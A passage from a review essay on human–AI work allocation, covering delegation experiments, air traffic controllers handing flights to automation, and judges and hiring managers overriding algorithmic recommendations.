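The AI's confidence scores remained useful when the task got harder. In a later experiment with low-resolution versions of the photographs, the AI's accuracy fell to 54 percent, while people working alone reached 48 percent. People who could delegate reached 51 percent and handed the AI fewer than 8 percent of the photographs. If the AI had instead handed a person every photograph on which its confidence was below 50 percent, the two together would have reached about 63 percent.

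### Whether feedback and information help

People who misjudge their own ability might judge it better if they saw their results. In 2021, Fügener and colleagues repeated the photograph task with 289 people and showed about half of them their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every photograph. This feedback made almost no difference. People who received it delegated 12.4 percent of photographs, compared with 12.0 percent for those who didn't, and their accuracy was 54.4 percent, compared with 53.4 percent.

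This is weak evidence that feedback is useless. Both groups were about 20 percentage points less accurate than the 2018 participants, which the researchers link to a wider fall in the performance of Mechanical Turk workers during the pandemic. In each group, half the participants delegated at most one of the 100 photographs. People who aren't paying much attention to the task probably won't learn much from the feedback.

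*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how feedback changes people's opinion of an AI. The 240 participants answered ten questions on each of three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day of travel and answering questions about pictures. They could answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. After every question, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

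Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, given how firmly they held their initial views. They also carried opinions from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next, even though the AI's skill at grammar did not predict its skill at planning trips.

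These beliefs affected what people delegated. Among people equally confident in themselves, those whose estimate of the AI was 10 points higher had about 21 percent higher odds of delegating. Among people with the same estimate of the AI, those who were 10 points more confident in themselves had about 14 percent lower odds.

The AI was equally accurate throughout each task, so the experiment provides evidence about kinds of work, but not about which questions people keep within a task. It does suggest how a coverage gap could last. Participants changed their minds slowly, even though they saw the AI's answers to questions they had answered themselves, which is like having a shadow run on every retained case. An operator without shadow runs has less to learn from, and may have formed their opinion of the machine on a different kind of case.

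Summaries may be more useful than individual results. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 240 people to judge whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on their age, education, occupation and working hours. For each of 12 cases, participants decided whether to leave the judgement to an AI that was, on average, more accurate than they were. One group received charts of how income varied with each attribute, such as the share of people with a PhD who earned more than $50,000. Another received charts of how often the AI was right about people with each attribute. A third group received both kinds and a fourth received neither.

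The income charts alone raised the team's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points compared with no charts, and the AI charts alone raised it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Having both sets of charts raised accuracy by 7.2 points, which was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the income charts help people judge their own chances of being right, while the AI charts help them judge the AI's. That would fit the basic allocation rule, which requires both judgments.

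More delegation doesn't fully explain the improvement. A gain of 7.2 points is about 0.87 more correct answers per participant. People with both kinds of chart delegated about 0.7 more cases than people with neither, so even if every additional delegation had turned a wrong answer into a right one, some of the gain would remain unexplained. The income charts also made the task easier, so part of the gain probably came from better answers on the cases that people kept.

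### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

If people are poor judges of what to keep, a designer can choose for them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by the economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, looks for the best way to do this in fact-checking. The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, and about 65 percent were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it rated 70 percent likely to be true were true.

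They first showed these estimates to 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements and could look things up online. When the AI's estimate was 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62 percent of the time. But when the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have been more accurate if they had always agreed with the AI. The best policy was therefore for the AI to decide those statements and for people to decide the rest.

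A second experiment tested this policy and several alternatives on 2,000 other people. The AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time.

| | People see the AI's estimates | People don't see them |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides the confident cases | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case | 72.3% | 68.9% |

Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing its estimates to the people who handled the rest added a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. This is because an AI's estimate is most informative when it's close to 0 or 100 percent, and the AI had already decided those cases. On the remaining cases, people were about equally accurate whatever the estimate was. Learning that the AI's estimate for a statement is 45 percent instead of 60 percent helps very little.

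When people had to decide everything, they also saw the confident estimates, and assistance added about 3.5 points. Even then, they didn't make full use of it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a perfect statistical method for combining the AI's estimates with people's own assessments would have reached only 75.3 percent, so there was little left to gain beyond letting the AI decide where it was confident.

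People made poor use of the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, an explanation similar to the one for the photograph experiments. In the first experiment, 29 percent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI's estimates would have raised it by only 0.1.

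Under this policy, people receive the cases that are hardest for the machine. They do worse on these cases than on many others, but giving them the work is still right because the machine would do even worse.

The number of such cases depends on the machine. The researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. They assumed that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's in 2024. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5 percent to 13.9 percent, and the benefit of involving people at all fell from 2.3 points to 0.4.

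### When people can check the answer

The photograph, income and multi-task experiments had people choose between doing the work themselves and letting the AI do it. Many real operators can also use the AI and check its output. Chiatti and colleagues offered this third option in the video experiment described at the start, and people chose it most often.

When a participant's trust was one point above their own average on a five-point scale, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But people often wanted to keep control of a system they trusted. They gave one of the top two trust ratings in 217 of the 392 trials, and in 172 of those 217 (79.3 percent) they still chose to check or reject the AI. Even at the highest rating, they chose checking 37 times and full delegation 27 times. Participants whose trust rating was below the top two chose full delegation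 in only three trials.

People may not check this often at work. Participants were only describing what they would do with a similar video in future, so they didn't have to spend any effort on checking. A person who plans to check everything may check less carefully after many items, or stop checking altogether.

The experiment provides slight evidence of such a drift. With each task, the odds that participants chose a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22 percent, but their trust did not rise similarly. They may have been getting used to the AI or getting tired, and seven tasks are too few to tell which.

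The results also show how much the available options affect what counts as a retained case. If participants can only keep a case or give it up, someone who would have chosen to check the AI's answer must pick one of those two. The experiment could then count this person, not quite accurately, as reluctant to delegate or as willing to delegate without oversight.

### Handing over hard cases to save effort

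Lubars and Tan's 2019 survey was an early study of these choices. As Spitzer and colleagues summarise it, motivation, risk, trust and difficulty all influence what people want to delegate. People might keep a difficult case because they don't trust a machine with it, or hand it over because it is tiring and they expect to get it wrong.

In laboratory experiments, people mostly tend to delegate hard cases. Spitzer and colleagues found that participants were more likely to delegate a case they rated as difficult. Their odds of delegating a case more than doubled when they rated themselves 10 points less suited to it, and also when they rated the AI 10 points more suited. Participants rated difficulty only after choosing, so some may have called a case difficult partly because they had already decided to delegate it. But they rated their own suitability before choosing, and they were still more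 likely to delegate cases for which they rated themselves less suited.

People may delegate tasks to save effort. In *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), people followed several moving targets among distractors on a screen, first alone and then with an algorithm that could take over as many targets as they liked. They were willing to hand over part of this demanding task. A later experiment, *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm* (Wahn and Schmitz, 2024), found that people were more willing to do so when they had something else to do with the attention they saved. This fits the trial by Ranes and colleagues, in which army aviators mostly automated the tasks that needed continual attention.

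But effort can't be the whole explanation. Spitzer's participants saved no work by delegating, because they had to judge all 12 people afterwards, yet they still delegated the cases they found difficult. In the photograph experiments, delegating always saved work, but most people rarely did it. People's beliefs about their own chances of being right explain both results better than a wish to avoid work does.

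People can also misjudge what they save by delegating. According to *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), AI help reliably reduced the effort of tasks but not their duration, and the tasks felt shorter because they took less effort. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a study of 498 people who could use a chatbot if they chose, reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. An operator who delegates to save effort may therefore delegate easy tasks too.

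### What decides which cases people keep

The experiments differ in ways that could change what people keep.

| Experiment | Who divided the work | Did delegating save work? | What stayed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fügener and colleagues | Participants | Yes | Most photographs, especially the easy ones |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Participants | No | Cases they felt suited to |
| Biswas and colleagues | Participants | Yes | Work where they doubted the AI or trusted themselves |
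| Chiatti and colleagues | Participants, planning for a future task | No, the task was hypothetical | The job of checking, even at high trust |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The designers | Yes | Statements the AI was unsure about |

Participants seem to have decided whether to delegate by comparing how well they expected to do with how well they expected the AI to do. This is roughly the right comparison, but their estimates were poor. People who decide this way will tend to delegate cases they find hard, unless they expect the machine to do even worse on them. The same comparison that led a participant to delegate a confusing photograph could therefore lead an operator to keep unusual cases, if the operator knows that the machine does badly on them.

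Expertise might improve people's estimates of their own ability, but the evidence is mixed. An earlier study by a team that included Agarwal and Moehring found that professional radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions but were not overconfident in their own judgement. The fact-checkers had nearly the opposite problem. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. But Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved people's knowledge of their own ability and experts sometimes had less of it than novices. If Agarwal and colleagues are right about professionals, they would be better than Mechanical Turk workers at choosing which of their own answers to doubt, but would still keep too many cases for themselves.

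None of these experiments tested accountability. Chiatti and colleagues think that people may keep control, even of a system they trust, when they feel personally answerable for the result. In the photograph experiments, participants lost five cents for a mistake whether it was theirs or the AI's. But a doctor or judge may find it much harder to defend a mistake by a machine they chose to trust than an honest mistake of their own, especially in difficult and serious cases. Professionals might therefore keep the kind of case that laboratory participants tend to delegate.

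### Limits of short tasks with known answers

The stakes in these experiments were low enough to make careless choices reasonable. In the first photograph experiment, people who could delegate labelled an average of three fewer photographs correctly than the AI would have alone, which cost them 15 cents over about an hour. Matching the 87 percent accuracy of the AI that delegated to people would have earned them another 65 cents. It's hard to tell from these results how people would choose if a mistake could injure a patient, or if a case were easy but an error would have terrible consequences.

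Laboratory tasks also need an answer key, which rules out cases where experts disagree or the outcome takes years to appear. The key can be wrong too. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database and judged the database's answer incorrect or ambiguous in 12. As machines improve, the official answer may be doubtful in a growing share of the cases that look hard for them.

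A coverage gap can't really arise in such an experiment either, because the researchers have the AI's answer to every item, including those that people keep, and choose the mix of easy and hard items in advance. Real operators may go months without seeing a particular kind of case, and in that time both their own skill and the machine can change.

Most importantly, the items in these experiments were independent, so giving one photograph to the AI didn't make the next one harder to label. In air traffic control, handing over one flight can change how difficult the others are.

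## Air traffic controllers choosing flights for automation

Controllers can share traffic with a computer in two main ways. In function-based allocation, the computer does the same jobs for every flight, such as finding conflicts or proposing solutions, and engineers give it more jobs over time. In flight-based allocation, the computer fully controls some flights and a controller fully controls the others. The computer starts with easy flights and takes on harder ones as it improves. De Rooij and colleagues compare this to driverless cars that do all the driving, but only in certain areas and weather. They favour flight-based allocation partly because controllers would still do the whole job on some flights and so stay in practice.

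The Maastricht centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany, plans to divide flights between controllers and a computer. Its ARGOS project would give the computer the "basic" flights, which need little attention, such as aircraft crossing at high altitude. Controllers would handle flights that have to change level several times or may interact with several others. The centre hopes the same number of staff could then manage larger or busier sectors.

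Verkade's Delft University of Technology thesis, *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control*, describes three stages in the plan for ARGOS. In the first, ARGOS only suggests routes and solutions to conflicts. In the second, it also sends instructions to aircraft by data link once a controller approves them. It controls basic flights without supervision only in the third stage, and can still call for a person when it can't handle a situation. The first two stages are therefore closer to function-based allocation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGOS as the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions, but ARGOS is not yet in operation.

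Under this plan, the easiest flights to hand over may save the least work. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) describe a proposal from the 1990s to put problem-free flights in a separate group. Doing so reduced workload only a little, because controllers already give such flights little attention. They conclude that the computer should also take some flights that need active control, though controllers might be less willing to give those up.

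### The Delft trial

The Delft simulator trial tested whether controllers would accept flight-based allocation and how they would divide the traffic. Each of the six Maastricht controllers had ten minutes of training, then spent 90 minutes with the same simulated traffic, based on an average day in February 2020. The 104 flights crossed two neighbouring sectors, Delta and Jever. Of these, 67 entered and left at the same level, 22 had to climb and 15 had to descend.

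The computer followed simple rules. It kept its own flights at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and brought each one to its exit point at the right altitude. It could change a flight's altitude but could not give it a new heading or a more direct route.

As each flight approached, the colour of its label suggested whether the controller or the automation should handle it. Each controller had a different set of suggestions, did not know the rule behind them and was free to ignore them. The table compares the suggestions with the share of flight time each controller kept. A flight counts as level if its entry and exit levels were no more than 2,000 feet apart.

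| Controller | Flights the labels suggested keeping | Level flight time kept | Climbing or descending flight time kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level flights | 24% | 17% |
| 2 | Climbing and descending flights | 3% | 34% |
| 3 | Flights entering Delta, the busier sector | 43% | 34% |
| 4 | Flights entering Jever | 8% | 20% |
| 5 | All flights | 14% | 21% |
| 6 | No flights | 18% | 35% |

The controllers kept 23 percent of flight time and gave the computer the other 77 percent. Three of them said they ignored the labels' suggestions. Controller 5, whose labels suggested keeping every flight, gave the computer about 80 percent of flight time. But only controllers 1 and 3 kept a larger share of level flights than of climbing and descending ones. Controller 3 followed the labels deliberately, and controller 1's labels suggested keeping level flights. The labels may therefore have influenced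 the controllers more than they noticed, although with only one person per labeling rule, controller 1's choices could also have been a personal habit.

The other four controllers kept a larger share of climbing and descending flights, which fits the idea that operators keep harder cases. A required change of level is a useful test of this idea because it is set by the flight plan rather than chosen by the controller. Such flights are also likely to be harder. De Rooij and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper that a controller checking two flights for a conflict looks first at their levels, then at their directions and, if necessary, at their speeds. If both flights are level and at different heights, the check ends at the first step. A climbing aircraft passes through the levels of many others, so more pairs need a full check, and its ground speed may change as it climbs, which makes its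 position harder to predict.

All six controllers agreed afterwards that "complex" climbing and descending flights need a person. Yet each of them left at least 65 percent of the time on climbing and descending flights to the computer. Splitting the flights into phases explains this apparent inconsistency.

### Keeping a phase and not a whole flight

Controllers often handed over a climbing or descending flight once the difficult part was done. *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the trial, reports that most flights went to the computer after receiving a direct path free of conflicts. An aircraft that climbed for a few minutes under a controller and then cruised for 15 under the computer would count as delegated for most of that time.

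The six runs contained 624 flights in total, counting each of the 104 flights once per controller. The computer had 235 of them from start to finish. About 280 changed hands at least once, and 43 percent of those spent less than a minute with the controller. That leaves roughly 110 that controllers kept throughout. The controllers' share of the work therefore depends heavily on how it is measured:

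| Measure | Controllers' share |
|---|---|
| Flights kept from start to finish | about 17% |
| Flight time | 23% |
| Altitude instructions issued | 30% |
| All instructions issued | 51% |
| Flights controlled at some point | 62% |

The controllers issued 51 percent of instructions in 23 percent of the flight time, which is about 3.5 times as many instructions per minute of flight as the computer issued. Much of this difference seems to come from what the computer couldn't do, rather than from controllers keeping the most demanding minutes. Only controllers could send aircraft on direct routes, and one did so for more than 50 flights. For altitude instructions, which both could issue, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The controllers also said they would have delegated more flights if the computer had been able to issue direct routes.

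Controllers kept some phases of flight under manual control for reasons that had little to do with difficulty. The display didn't show when the computer would start a climb or descent, so several controllers took flights back as descent approached to avoid being surprised, though they later said that the computer's actions had not surprised them. Controller 4 left the sector almost entirely to the computer for about an hour, then began redirecting flights by hand. The controller called this a test of the automation, but de Rooij and colleagues suspect boredom.

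A log of the flights controllers chose to handle themselves would include climbs that were hard to predict, routine shortcuts, flights taken back out of caution and flights taken because a controller had too little to do. It wouldn't show whether the controllers handled these flights better than the computer would have. The trial had no run in which the computer controlled the same flights throughout, and the researchers had designed the computer's rules to work perfectly in the simulated airspace.

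### Conflicts between a human flight and a computer flight

A conflict arises when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. It is a mixed conflict if a controller is handling one aircraft and the computer is handling the other. In the trial, the controller had to solve every mixed conflict because the computer had no information about the controller's plans.

Controllers spotted nearly all of these conflicts early enough to avoid them. In one case, though, the simulator's short-term conflict alert took the controller by surprise. Flights under the computer's control had blue labels, and the controller explained that the aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". All six controllers said they paid less attention to blue flights, much as they do with flights they have passed to a colleague, although they knew they were still responsible for the blue ones.

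One missed conflict in nine hours of simulation is far too little data to estimate a rate, but the problem is likely to recur. A controller hands over an easy flight and stops watching it. If that flight later comes into conflict with one the controller kept, the controller must resolve the conflict under the rule, but may have forgotten where the automated flight was. This can happen even if both flights were easy when the controller decided which to hand over.

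De Rooij and colleagues (2022) describe other ways to handle mixed conflicts. The computer could propose a solution and wait for approval, or carry it out unless the controller objected in time. It could also steer its own flights around the controller's. This would save the controller work, but moving only one of the two aircraft can produce a clumsy solution. The 2024 paper adds that a controller and a computer might keep reacting to each other's changes.

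It may be better to prevent mixed conflicts by having the same side, human or computer, control flights that are likely to meet. Controller 3 did something similar, handing flights to the computer as they moved from Delta into Jever because a lone manual flight among automated ones was hard to manage. Whether it makes sense to automate a flight can therefore depend on who controls the flights around it.

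### Why workload did not follow coverage

The controllers rated their workload from 0 to 100 every three minutes. These ratings did not correlate significantly with the share of flights under the computer's control. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that this may be because controllers still issued half of the instructions, no matter how few flights they controlled at any moment.

Mixed conflicts are another possible explanation. Suppose a sector has 20 flights and the controller must watch every pair that includes at least one of their own. If they keep *h* flights, they must watch *h*(*h* − 1)/2 pairs among their own flights and *h*(20 − *h*) mixed pairs.

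| Flights kept | Pairs of the controller's own flights | Mixed pairs | Total to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| 5 | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a controller hands ten of twenty flights to a computer, the number of pairs to watch for conflicts falls by only about a quarter, because the delegated flights could still conflict with the ones the controller kept. Counting pairs overstates the work, since the flights in most pairs never come near each other, but it shows how delegating the first few flights could bring little relief. If the computer could reliably avoid the controller's flights, the controller would have to watch only the 45 pairs among the ten flights kept.

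The trial was not a strong test of workload, however. Maastricht controllers normally handle 20 to 25 flights in an area of this size, and the simulation averaged 21, with no radio conversations. Controller 5's ratings never rose above 24, so there was little room for improvement. Nobody did a fully manual run for comparison.

The simulation also makes it hard to predict how much controllers would delegate in real traffic, because it had no wind, no emergencies and pilots who obeyed instantly. These conditions made a simple rule-based computer easier to trust, so coverage with similar automation in a real sector may be lower than 77 percent. A computer that could issue direct routes might raise coverage. Neither effect can be estimated from six volunteers, two of whom weren't licensed for that group of sectors.

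### Allocation by expected interactions

The controllers' objections to the suggestions led to further experiments. Three of the six had rejected division by sector outright because they thought the choice should depend on the traffic situation. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), controllers rated how complex an extra flight would be when added to a snapshot of real traffic. Individual ratings differed, but the method reliably identified the most and least complex flights. This is encouraging for an allocation rule, because a computer could start with flights that most controllers consider easy without learning each person's preferences.

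The thesis ends with a more realistic version of the original trial, in which the computer could do more and communicated more. Controllers compared two rules for allocating flights, one based on traffic flow and the other on expected interactions with other flights. They preferred the interaction-based rule, which also had small efficiency benefits. De Rooij concludes that the computer should be able to issue the same instructions as a controller and should follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres, partly to reduce mixed conflicts.

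A good measure of complexity may still not persuade controllers to accept the computer's allocation. Verkade built an allocator that predicts how many other flights an aircraft will meet, based on overlaps in altitude, position and time. It also accounts for the expected number of mixed interactions and is designed to give the controller and the computer at least a minimum number of flights each. In tests, it consistently gave the more complex flights to the controller while keeping the workload balanced. But when two professional controllers used it, they reassigned many flights and had little trust in either the allocator or the automation. With only two participants, it is hard to tell whether they disagreed with the allocator's choices or didn't want the computer to control those flights.

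### When the computer hands a flight back

A controller who delegates a flight to automation may have to take it back at a bad moment. Hunger and Theis (2025) studied this in *Importance of Delegation and Redelegation in Human-Autonomy-Teamed Air Traffic Control*. At a workshop in Langen, Germany, in autumn 2024, seven working controllers tried short scenarios on a prototype and then said when control should pass between controller and automation.

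| Situation | Controllers who chose it, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| *The controller should hand over:* | |
| Routine tasks the computer can do | 6 |
| A flight passing through, after the controller has solved its conflict | 6 |
| When overloaded | 1 |
| *The computer should hand back:* | |
| Emergencies | 7 |
| Conflicts it struggles to solve | 7 |
| Mixed conflicts | 5 |
| Flights affected by weather | 5 |
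| Pilot requests | 1 |

These controllers preferred to hand over flights after solving a conflict, which is what the Maastricht controllers did. Their reluctance to delegate when overloaded is more surprising, since relieving busy controllers is a main reason for automating flights. Checking which flights to hand over may take attention that an overloaded controller doesn't have. Six of the seven wanted the computer to request a flight whenever it could handle one, which could help.

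All seven controllers wanted flights back in emergencies and when the computer had failed to resolve a conflict. The controller would then have little time to act and might not have been paying the flight much attention. Bainbridge worried about this kind of sudden takeover. Some controllers in the workshop had to look closely at the display to notice that the computer had returned a flight. However, the controllers' stated preferences only describe what they think they would want. The digital controller did not yet work, so Hunger and Theis had scripted the transfers in advance, and nobody had to take over a real conflict under pressure.

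### Where controllers draw the line

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) reports on another set of workshops, held at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, about what controllers would accept from a digital assistant. The participants were eight controller instructors, each with more than 15 years of experience, and several students. The assistant handles supporting tasks, such as a routine change of transponder code. Controllers keep all the work of detecting and solving conflicts, and the assistant may not take over tasks for any flight in a suspected conflict.

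This limit is stricter than the one in the Delft trial, where the computer solved conflicts between its own flights. It is also harder to apply than a list of permitted tasks, because the same instruction can be allowed for one purpose but not another. For example, the assistant may suggest a speed change to keep traffic flowing or a direct route to shorten a journey, but it may not suggest either to keep aircraft apart.

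A controller may also have a plan that the computer cannot detect. They might delay a routine instruction to keep their options open, or wait for a pilot to read back an earlier one. A computer that issued the instruction could spoil the plan, even if the instruction was harmless in itself. This is a good reason for controllers to handle an apparently easy flight themselves, though an observer with only the traffic data would probably mistake that choice for distrust of the automation.

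In its most active mode, the assistant takes over a supporting task unless the controller vetoes it. The controllers thought the proposed five seconds for a veto was much too short and suggested 10 or 15. They also wanted several minutes' notice of changes in the level of automation and the ability to take back a task the assistant hadn't started. Some worried that heavy use would erode their skills. Most of these details came up in the last workshop, which only two controllers attended, so the suggested times are preferences, not tested safety limits.

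### Testing the computer on traffic that people keep

If controllers always handle conflicts and difficult climbs themselves, there will be no record of how the automation performs in those cases. Shadow runs, in which the computer generates instructions that are not carried out, can only partly fill this gap. Once the computer's instruction differs from the controller's, it would have put the aircraft somewhere else, so the computer's later answers no longer apply to the real traffic. Testing what would have happened next requires a simulator.

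Carvell and colleagues, from the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, have developed an exam that could serve this purpose. They adapted the simulator exercises from NATS's basic course for trainee controllers. An AI agent can practise on about 30 exercises, then has to control all the traffic in three half-hour exercises it hasn't seen before. Instructors grade its safety, control of aircraft, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, and a certified assessor decides whether its performance in each area is satisfactory. The agent has to pass in all four areas.

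To check the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some completed by trainees and some by AI agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and was about the same for the agents as for the trainees.

The group tested two agents that were still in development. In January 2025, Falcon, which searches for efficient routes, was satisfactory only in coordination. Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, failed in every area. Its developers revised it using the instructors' feedback, and in August 2025 it passed in every area except safety.

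Neither agent let two aircraft come too close, so the safety failures had other causes. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. For example, if one aircraft has to climb through another's level, the controller can stop its climb 1,000 feet below the other until the two have passed. The assessor recorded six occasions when Hawk failed to ensure separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction. Counting only near misses would have left out all seven. The Maastricht controllers came to trust their computer because they saw it perform well, but nobody graded its methods like this.

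Carvell and colleagues designed the examination for agents that control a whole sector, and its exercises include conflicts that the agents can't decline. A centre could add exercises based on the flights its controllers tend to keep, to test how the computer handles such flights before giving it real ones.

Even so, the basic course is much simpler than real operations, and passing it would not show that a computer was ready for every flight that controllers keep for themselves. The examination leaves out radio conversations, fixes most agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and excludes conflicts that a controller would solve by negotiating with a neighbouring unit. An agent could therefore pass without facing the kind of problem with neighbouring airspace that led one Maastricht controller to keep the Beluga.

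## Judges, caseworkers and managers who override algorithms

In many courts, child-welfare agencies and firms, an algorithm scores nearly every case, and a person then follows the score or overrides it. The records include both the algorithm's score and the person's decision, unlike records of flights that air traffic controllers handle themselves instead of delegating. Researchers can therefore study whether people decide better than the algorithm when they override it.

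The best argument for allowing overrides is that people know things that aren't in the algorithm's inputs, which economists call private information. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, and 20 of them would miss their court date if released. Even if the algorithm makes the best possible use of its inputs, its score doesn't separate those 20 from the other 80. A judge who knows which defendants have an untreated addiction might do better.

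But people also notice facts that predict nothing. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites earlier research linking judges' decisions to a defendant's appearance and to whether the local football team won that week. An override based on someone's looks is recorded in the file the same way as one based on a good reason. Telling them apart requires data on outcomes, which don't exist for defendants who stayed in jail.

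### Comparing bail judges with their algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial. For each case, they received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and some details that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. They usually decided based on this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

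The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. About 16 percent of cases came with a recommendation to detain, but these accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

Some judges release more people than others, and that alone would produce overrides. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared the judge with a rule that released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who was simply more lenient than the algorithm's designers would see the same rate of misconduct among the people released as under the rule. A judge with useful private information would see less misconduct, and one who ranked defendants badly would see more.

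A rule that releases defendants below a given risk score would free some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. This is called the selective labels problem. The researchers could work around it because the court's schedule matched judges with defendants more or less at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent if every defendant had been released. They did the same for defendants below each risk score to estimate the algorithm's results at different release rates.

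This result depends on the random matching. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though this figure has a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

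A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that the judges jailed defendants who were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. If 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, the rate for those jailed would have been only about 9 percent. This estimate is very uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 percent figure would change it by about six points.

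These results are averages over each judge's whole caseload, so a judge in the bottom 90 percent may still have made many good overrides. They also depend on bail judges having a single, measurable aim. A sentencing judge may weigh more than the risk of a new offence, so more new offences wouldn't prove that the judge had made a mistake.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Their success doesn't seem to have been luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second. Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a group more likely to beat the algorithm and a group that very probably did worse, and compared the two.

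| | Better group compared with the others |
|---|---|
| How often they overrode the algorithm | No significant difference |
| Experience, politics, law degree | No significant difference |
| Former police officers | 25 points less likely to be in the better group |
| Setting monetary bail | 10 points less often |
| Requiring drug or alcohol conditions | 9 points more often |
| Requiring supervision before trial | 13 points more often |

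The researchers tested whether private information explained the gap by training a model to predict each group's decisions using only the data available to the algorithm. The two sets of predicted decisions led to almost the same misconduct rate. The better judges' real decisions had better results than their predicted ones, while the other judges' real decisions had worse results, so relying on something beyond the algorithm's data helped only the better judges.

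The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone or lived out of state, though neither predicted misconduct well. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

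This is good evidence that private information can help, but some of the better judges' advantage may not come from prediction. If a judge orders addiction treatment and the defendant then turns up in court, the treatment may be the reason. Because the algorithm only ranked people, the comparison can't show whether a judge did better by predicting trouble or by preventing it.

Judges may also follow or override a score for reasons that have nothing to do with information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. An earlier version of the paper suggests that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can share the blame for it.

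Fear of blame can also make judges follow an algorithm more often. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. If their earlier overrides had mostly rested on good private information, giving them up would probably have done more harm.

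### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, reached a similar conclusion about managers. They studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

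Workers the firms hired using the test stayed about 25 percent longer than those hired without it. This mattered because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

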